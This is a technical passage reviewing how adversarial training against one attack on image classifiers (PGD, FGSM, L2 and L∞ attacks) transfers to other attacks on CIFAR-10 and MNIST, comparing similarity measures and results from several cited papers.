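*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) splits well-known attacks into interchangeable parts. Each attack has one of four loss functions, one of three ways of reweighting the gradient, one of three norms and one of four optimisers. It may also use a random start, a change of variables that keeps pixels within their legal range, or both. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

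In this scheme, PGD differs from BIM only in its random start, and L2 BIM only in its norm. FGSM has the same parts as BIM but stops after one step. The number of shared parts doesn't predict transfer. By that measure FGSM training should be the best substitute for BIM training, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it can fail completely. The number is also the same for every dataset, so it can't explain why L∞ training protects against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

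A shared norm predicts transfer no better, since FGSM and PGD also share one. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 PGD and tracked its accuracy under that attack and under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also searches for small L2 perturbations. Accuracy under one could rise while accuracy under the other fell. The two attacks use different loss functions, and the Carlini-Wagner version had no fixed perturbation budget.

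The same paper trains networks on attacks in each norm and tests them on attacks in the other, using both datasets. It uses a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a small network with three fully connected layers for MNIST.

| Data and test attack | Ordinary training | L2 PGD training | L∞ PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 PGD, ε = 0.5 | 19.9% | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.0% | 9.7% | 39.5% |
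| MNIST, L2 PGD, ε = 2 | 1.8% | 63.5% | 10.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ PGD, ε = 0.3 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 59.2% |

L∞ training achieved 92% of L2 training's gain against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, but 13% on MNIST. The kinds of training and test attacks were the same on both datasets, so the difference must come from the data, the network or the budgets.

Transfer also depends on which of the two attacks is used for training. On CIFAR-10, L2 training achieved only 25% of the gain against L∞ PGD. Symmetric measures of similarity, such as shared parts, shared norms and the angle between two perturbations, have the same value in both directions, so they can't predict both this 25% and the 92% for transfer from L∞ to L2.

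The 92% probably comes from an L2 attack weaker than its stated budget. The attack is listed as taking 40 steps of 2/255. If 2/255 is the L2 length of each step, the attack can move at most 0.31 from its starting point. A better-tuned L∞-trained network from the same paper scored 70.0% under this attack but 57.7% under AutoAttack at the same nominal budget. The conclusion that transfer is far better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST should still hold, because it matches the results of stronger tests by Maini and colleagues.

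### Overlap of the allowed perturbations

A model that is truly robust to every perturbation in its training budget is, by definition, robust to a test attack that uses only those perturbations. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call such an attack "foreseen" and call an attack "unforeseen" when its set of perturbations strictly contains the training budget. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 and an L∞ box of half-width 8/255 fit neither definition, because each contains points that the other lacks. Dai et al. therefore test on the union of the two.

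Partial overlap between the L2 ball and the L∞ box might give partial transfer. About 21% of points drawn at random from the L2 ball of radius 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 image lie inside the box. Each of a point's 3,072 values has a standard deviation of about 0.009, so the edge of the box is about 3.5 standard deviations away, and on average 1.6 values fall outside it.

For MNIST, with an L2 budget of 2 and an L∞ budget of 0.3, the edge of the L∞ box is 4.2 standard deviations away. On average, only 0.02 values per point fall outside the box, so about 98% of the points in the L2 ball lie inside it (ignoring clipping). L∞ training therefore covers nearly all of the L2 ball's volume on MNIST and about a fifth on CIFAR-10, yet it transfers better to L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

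The share of the L2 ball's volume that lies inside the box is a misleading guide to transfer, because an L2 attack doesn't pick its perturbation at random. The 2% of the MNIST ball outside the box includes the perturbations that push a few pixels across a threshold, and a decision-based attack can find them. Transfer depends on whether the perturbations that would fool the trained model lie inside the box, and the two budgets aren't enough to determine that.

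### Direction of the perturbation

Direction seems a more promising measure, since it uses the model's gradient. For a gradient g with d entries, the cosine between the FGSM step and the one-step L2 attack is

cos = sign(g) · g / (√d · ‖g‖₂) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

For the three-pixel gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) used earlier, the cosine is 1 / (1.73 × 0.68), or about 0.85. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine is close to √(2/π), about 0.80, when the dimension is high. If only one of the 3,072 entries is non-zero, the cosine is 0.018.

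Random noise in d dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√d with any fixed direction, including one from FGSM, BIM or an L2 attack. This is 0.018 on CIFAR-10 and 0.036 on MNIST.

For a linear classifier, the cosine predicts L2 robustness exactly, because it contains the same ratio of norms as the L2 distance D. If the classifier only just survives L∞ budget ε, then

D = cos × ε√d

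On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, any cosine above 0.29 is enough to withstand the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

The table below compares direction and overlap on the earlier cases. The cosines assume a linear loss and, for the L2 attacks, normally distributed gradient entries.

| Training attack → test | Test perturbations inside the training box | Cosine | Did training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM → PGD, CIFAR-10 | all | 1 | No, at 8/255 |
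| PGD → L2 attacks, ε = 0.5, CIFAR-10 | about 21% | 0.80 | Yes, a lot |
| PGD → L2 attacks, ε = 2, MNIST | about 98% | 0.80 | Very little |
| PGD → Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | practically none | 0.02 | Yes |
| PGD → Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3, MNIST | practically none | 0.04 | No, it did harm |

The pair of attacks whose perturbations have the highest cosine similarity has the worst transfer. FGSM and PGD perturb an input in similar directions only while the loss is nearly linear, and training on FGSM can reduce the error on FGSM examples by making the loss more curved. The cosine similarity measured on an ordinary network can therefore be very different after adversarial training, as Tramèr and colleagues found for single-step training.

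Even cosine similarity measured on the trained model isn't reliable. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, PGD restarts ended in nearly perpendicular directions, so by this measure two PGD runs are about as different from each other as PGD is from random noise.

The noise results also show a weakness of cosine similarity, because it doesn't account for the length of a perturbation. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10. With the typical cosine of 0.018, the noise usually moves the image about 0.1 in any one direction that matters to the classifier, which is a fifth of the usual L2 budget. Training that moves the decision boundary further away can therefore help against both the attack and the noise, even though their directions are nearly orthogonal.

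Using the linear formula, Schott and colleagues' median distances give a cosine of 0.15 for the PGD-trained MNIST network and 0.49 for the undefended one. A tester wouldn't find the 0.15 by computing the gradient at a clean image, because the PGD-trained network's thresholding filters have zero gradient there.

### Distance in the model's features

A distance between features measures how differently a particular model responds to two perturbations. Dai and colleagues use it to limit how much the loss can rise between the training attack and an unforeseen one. They divide the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. S is the training set of perturbed images around x, and T is the larger test set. Variation is the greatest distance between the features of any two images in a set N(x), averaged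 over the data:

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Their bound is then

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The constant ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and σ limits how fast the scores can change with the features. The proof compares the worst image in T with the worst image in S. Their features can be at most V(h, T) apart, and ρ and σ convert that distance into a limit on the difference in loss.

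This bound can be large even if the two sets are identical, because it depends on T alone. An appendix gives a tighter version with the directed Hausdorff distance:

H(T, S) = max over x₁ in T of [ min over x₂ in S of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Each image in T has a distance to the image in S with the closest features, and the measure is the largest of these distances. It is zero when S contains all of T.

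Suppose an image has two pixels, the features are the pixels themselves, S is the box of half-width 1, and T is that box plus a disc of radius 1.2. The point of T furthest from the box is (1.2, 0) or one of its mirror images. The nearest point of the box is (1, 0), so the directed Hausdorff distance is 0.2. The variation is the distance between opposite corners of the box, 2.83. With both constants equal to 1, the tighter bound allows the loss to rise by 0.2 and the looser one by 2.83.

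Now suppose the model multiplies the first pixel by 10. The threat models haven't changed, but (1.2, 0) now has the features (12, 0), and the closest point of the box has the features (10, 0). The distance between them is 2, ten times what it was. The same two attacks can therefore be close for one model and far apart for another, which is necessary to explain the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

The distance also depends on which attack it is measured from. With raw pixels as features, the furthest point of the L2 ball of radius 0.5 is 0.47 from the CIFAR-10 box, but a corner of the box is 1.24 from the ball. This fits the finding that, at these budgets, L∞ training protects better against L2 attacks than L2 training does against L∞ attacks.

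### When small variation carries over

A developer who doesn't know the test attack can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore ask when a small variation over S guarantees a small one over T. They need an expansion function s that is zero at zero, grows steadily from there and satisfies

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor under consideration. They prove that such a function exists between L_p threat models for linear feature extractors that don't stretch some directions vastly more than others. The guarantee is weak, however. For L∞ training on CIFAR-10 and an added L2 ball of radius 0.5, the formula in their proof allows the variation to grow at least 55-fold.

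They also give a case with no expansion function, in which S contains only the clean image, as in ordinary training. The variation over S is then always zero, but the variation over T can be anything.

The same happens on MNIST with a thresholding network, whose features are the pixels rounded to black or white. No perturbation inside an L∞ box of 0.3 changes a rounded pixel, so the variation over S is zero. An L2 attack with budget 2 can flip 15 pixels and move the features by √15, about 3.9. Low variation under the training attack therefore doesn't guarantee low variation under the L2 attack. The condition fails on the same kind of network that lacked L2 robustness in the experiments.

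For CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues estimated the expansion from networks they had trained. They computed variation for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 per training attack, drew the lowest straight line through zero that lay above all the points, and used its slope to predict a particular network's loss. The features here are the class scores, so σ is 1, and for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, ρ is √2. The predicted loss is therefore the loss under the training attack plus √2 times the slope times the training variation. The slopes in this table follow from their figures. Loss under the training attack was 0.93 for the L∞-trained network and 0.64 for the L2-trained one. The spatial attack moves pixels instead of changing their values.

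| Training attack | Added at test time | Slope | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| L∞, 8/255 | spatial | 1.3 | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | 1.7 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | 1.2 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| L2, 0.5 | spatial | 14 | 16.51 | 12.26 |
| L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 | 16 | 18.52 | 2.65 |

Adding the L2 ball to L∞ training didn't raise the loss, measured to two decimal places, and that pair has the smallest slope in the table. Adding the L∞ ball to L2 training roughly quadrupled the loss, and the slope for that pair is 16. For both training attacks, the addition with the smallest slope raised the loss least.

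Most of the predicted losses are far too high, and one is slightly below the measured loss, so they aren't strict upper limits. For both training attacks, the slopes also put the other two additions in the wrong order, with the larger L∞ attack predicted to be harder than the spatial one. Feature expansion did correctly predict the attack with the best transfer both times, but with only three additions per training attack, that could be luck.

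### Training for small variation

Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method called variation regularization. It adds a penalty to the adversarial training loss:

λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

PGD searches for the two perturbed images whose features differ most, and training makes those features more similar. The method uses only the training attack, so its results on other attacks fairly test whether lower sensitivity transfers.

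These are the results after L∞ training at 8/255, without and with the penalty. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under both the training attack and the other attack tested.

| Network and data | Clean images | L∞, 12/255 | L2, ε = 1 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% → 72.9% | 28.1% → 33.7% | 24.9% → 24.4% | 4.4% → 18.6% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.9% → 72.7% | 28.7% → 35.1% | 20.9% → 22.3% | 2.3% → 25.3% |
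| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% → 77.8% | 26.1% → 28.4% | 30.8% → 32.1% | 7.3% → 10.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 54.9% → 49.0% | 12.6% → 16.5% | 14.4% → 15.8% | 4.0% → 5.0% |

The penalty helped most against the spatial attack and larger L∞ perturbations, but did little for L2 robustness. Three networks gained less than two points, and the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 lost half a point. For a developer worried about L2 attacks, such small gains would not justify a ten-point drop in clean accuracy.

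The penalty worked better after L2 training. It raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 34.7% to 40.7% at L2 budget 1, and from 6.4% to 13.4% at L∞ budget 12/255, while clean accuracy fell by about three points. So the penalty can improve L2 robustness, but mainly when the network has already trained on L2 perturbations.

The ImageNette result is more encouraging for plain L∞ training. ImageNette has ten ImageNet classes, and the researchers resized its images to 224 by 224 pixels. An L∞-trained network had 49.63% accuracy under the training attack, and the same accuracy when they added L2 attacks of length 1. The L2 attacks fooled no image that the L∞ attack hadn't already fooled. But a length of 1 is small for images of that size, so the result doesn't show whether the network would also withstand larger L2 attacks.

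### The gap between two arbitrary attacks

A later paper drops the requirement that one threat model contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider a developer who trains on one attack, deploys the model and then fine-tunes it as new attacks appear. For any two attacks, they limit the difference between the model's losses:

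loss₁ − loss₂ ≤ M₁ · average over images of (r₁ + r₂) + D

Here r₁ and r₂ are the furthest each attack can move the model's raw class scores from their clean-image values. M₁ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with those scores, and D accounts for the limited number of images. For a loss of at most 1, with 10,000 images and 95% confidence, D is about 0.014.

This bound applies directly to L∞ PGD and L2 BIM, but it doesn't measure how similar they are. If the two attacks were identical and each moved the scores by 2, the true gap would be zero, but the bound would be 4 (with M₁ = 1) plus D. The bound does show that a model whose scores barely move under either attack can't have a large gap between them, so this insensitivity is enough for transfer even if the attacks aren't similar.

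This leads to a training method that penalises the distance between the scores on a clean image and the furthest scores the attack can reach. Dai and colleagues tested it with more than 100 combinations of attacks. For a sequence of L2, spatial and recolouring attacks, they report that the share of images classified correctly under every attack rose by 5.48%.

They also tried penalties that need less computation, which compare the scores on a clean image with those on a copy with random Gaussian or uniform noise. These improved robustness to new attacks after the initial training, but during fine-tuning they found the attack-based penalty essential. This fits the noise experiments, in which stability under noise and robustness to attacks were related, but a large gain in one could come with a small gain in the other.

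A fixed similarity score also can't account for how a network is trained. When the researchers fine-tuned an L2-trained network on the spatial attack alone, it lost some of its L2 robustness. The network had by then trained on both attacks, and their similarity had not changed, so the loss came from the order of training. The details of training also mattered as much as the choice of attack in Kang and colleagues' elastic training, which made networks weaker against other attacks only at larger budgets.

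### Similarity that identifies or ranks attacks

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify which attack had produced a perturbation. They ran nine attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained with L∞ PGD, using only airplane images, and subtracted the clean image from each attacked image to get the perturbation. They rescaled each perturbation separately and trained the last layer of a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, to identify the attack.

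The classifier identified the attack correctly 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. With five attacks, its accuracy was 66.3%. It often confused L∞ PGD with a version of DeepFool at the same budget, but a classifier trained on just those two told them apart 63% of the time. Some examples from the weaker Carlini-Wagner attack were hard to identify because the attack had stopped early and left almost no perturbation.

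The evidence supports Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that the attacks produce different distributions of perturbations, but it doesn't show that robustness fails to transfer between them. The network that supplied the perturbations scored 47.3% under L∞ PGD, the attack it was trained on, 46.3% under that DeepFool attack and 44.8% under L∞ AutoAttack. The classifier didn't confuse AutoAttack with PGD as it did DeepFool, yet training on PGD protected against both almost equally well.

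If two attacks produced identical perturbations on the trained model, the model's accuracy under them would have to match. But a classifier's ability to tell two attacks apart doesn't show that the model's accuracy will differ, because the classifier may be using a pattern that has no effect on the model's answer. High classifier accuracy is therefore useful for building a detector that identifies attacks, but it is weak evidence about robustness.

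Treating attacks as different kinds of data led to a method that trains on several attacks and penalises differences between their average losses. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean images, L∞ PGD, L∞ DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples classified 16.9% of images correctly under every attack in a group it had not seen in training. Adding the penalty raised this to 27.9%, but plain L∞ PGD training reached 28.9%. The penalty also did not help under L2 AutoAttack, where accuracy was 59.2% without it and 58.4% with it.

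Sheatsley and colleagues compared 576 attacks by strength. To bring accuracy below 1% on MNIST, BIM needed a budget of 0.28 on a normalised scale and PGD needed 0.29. They ranked 40th and 49th among the 192 L∞ attacks, so PGD's random start made little difference to strength here.

The effect of other parts of an attack depended on the norm. A change of variables made L∞ attacks clearly weaker, while L2 attacks performed similarly whichever parts they used. A random start was a poor choice for attacks that limit the number of changed pixels, because it immediately changed most of the pixels allowed. Across seven datasets, relative attack performance depended on the data and the threat model, especially for adversarially trained models.

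Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. DeepFool lowered accuracy on MNIST almost immediately, but it ranked 136th of 192 L2 attacks when the criterion was getting accuracy below 1%, which it never did. Such a ranking helps a tester choose strong attacks, but it doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on one of them. For example, FGSM and a short run of BIM are both usually weaker than a longer run of BIM, but only FGSM training is known to collapse at a perturbation budget where multi-step training works.

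### Which measures faced unseen attacks

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, come closest to testing a feature distance on attacks left out of training. They train a discriminator network to tell the features of clean images from those of attacked ones. The main network learns to classify images and to make the two kinds of features indistinguishable.

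A result from domain adaptation, the study of models that face a new kind of data, links the discriminator's success to the error under attack:

error under attack ≤ clean error + d/2 + c

Here c is a constant and d is a distance between the clean and attacked features, which the researchers estimate as

d ≈ 2 · |α − 1|

where α is the share of clean images the discriminator recognises as clean plus the share of attacked images it recognises as attacked. A discriminator that guesses has α = 1, so d is zero. One that recognises 90% of clean images and 70% of attacked ones has α = 1.6, so d is 1.2 and the bound allows 60 extra points of error, plus c.

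On CIFAR-10, they trained the discriminator only on L∞ PGD at ε = 0.031. They ran several types of attack at many budgets and plotted the estimated distance against the extra error each attack caused. They report that the distance predicted the extra error with high accuracy, including for attacks that the network hadn't trained on, but they give no correlation figure in the paper's text.

Raising any attack's budget tends to increase both the feature distance and the error, so a plot that mixes budgets would show the two rising together even if the distance couldn't distinguish between types of attack at equal strength. A more demanding test would compare attacks that damage an ordinary network about equally.

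PGD also overstates the networks' robustness. One version scored 59.4% under L∞ PGD but 37.3% under AutoAttack, and the other fell from 44.4% to 34.5%. With ordinary adversarial training, the score fell only from 40.1% to 36.1%. Part of the extra error in the plot may therefore reflect which attacks were weakened by misleading gradients.

The paper also reports large gains against L2 PGD, where accuracy averaged over many budgets rose from 0.20 with adversarial training to 0.54. Under AutoAttack, the corresponding rise was from 0.22 to at most 0.24. Without L2 results from more varied attacks, the 0.54 is not good evidence of L2 robustness.

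Bashivan and colleagues also tried directly penalising the distance between clean and attacked features on MNIST, without a discriminator. Robust accuracy reached only about 80%, and the gain transferred poorly to stronger and unseen attacks. Variation regularization gave better results on photographs, but it adds its penalty to full adversarial training. Keeping feature distances small may be most useful when combined with training on attacked images.

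The other measures have had less demanding tests, at least as predictors:

| Measure | What researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Shared parts, shared norm, overlap or cosine | None of these studies tested them as predictors of transfer |
| Attack classifier | New images, but the same attacks as in training |
| Expansion slope | Fitted with the test attacks themselves |
| Variation and class-score penalties | Unseen attacks, but as training methods, not as predictors |
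| Clean-to-attacked feature distance | Unseen attack types and budgets, with no reported correlation |

The measures that work best are of limited practical use because estimating the feature distance for L2 BIM requires running L2 BIM on the trained model, and the tester can then count the errors directly. A feature distance saves work only if it can be estimated without running the test attack, or if it holds for a whole family of models. The expansion slope was meant to hold for a family of models, but it predicted a loss of 7.86 for an L∞-trained network whose measured loss, with L2 attacks included, was 0.93.
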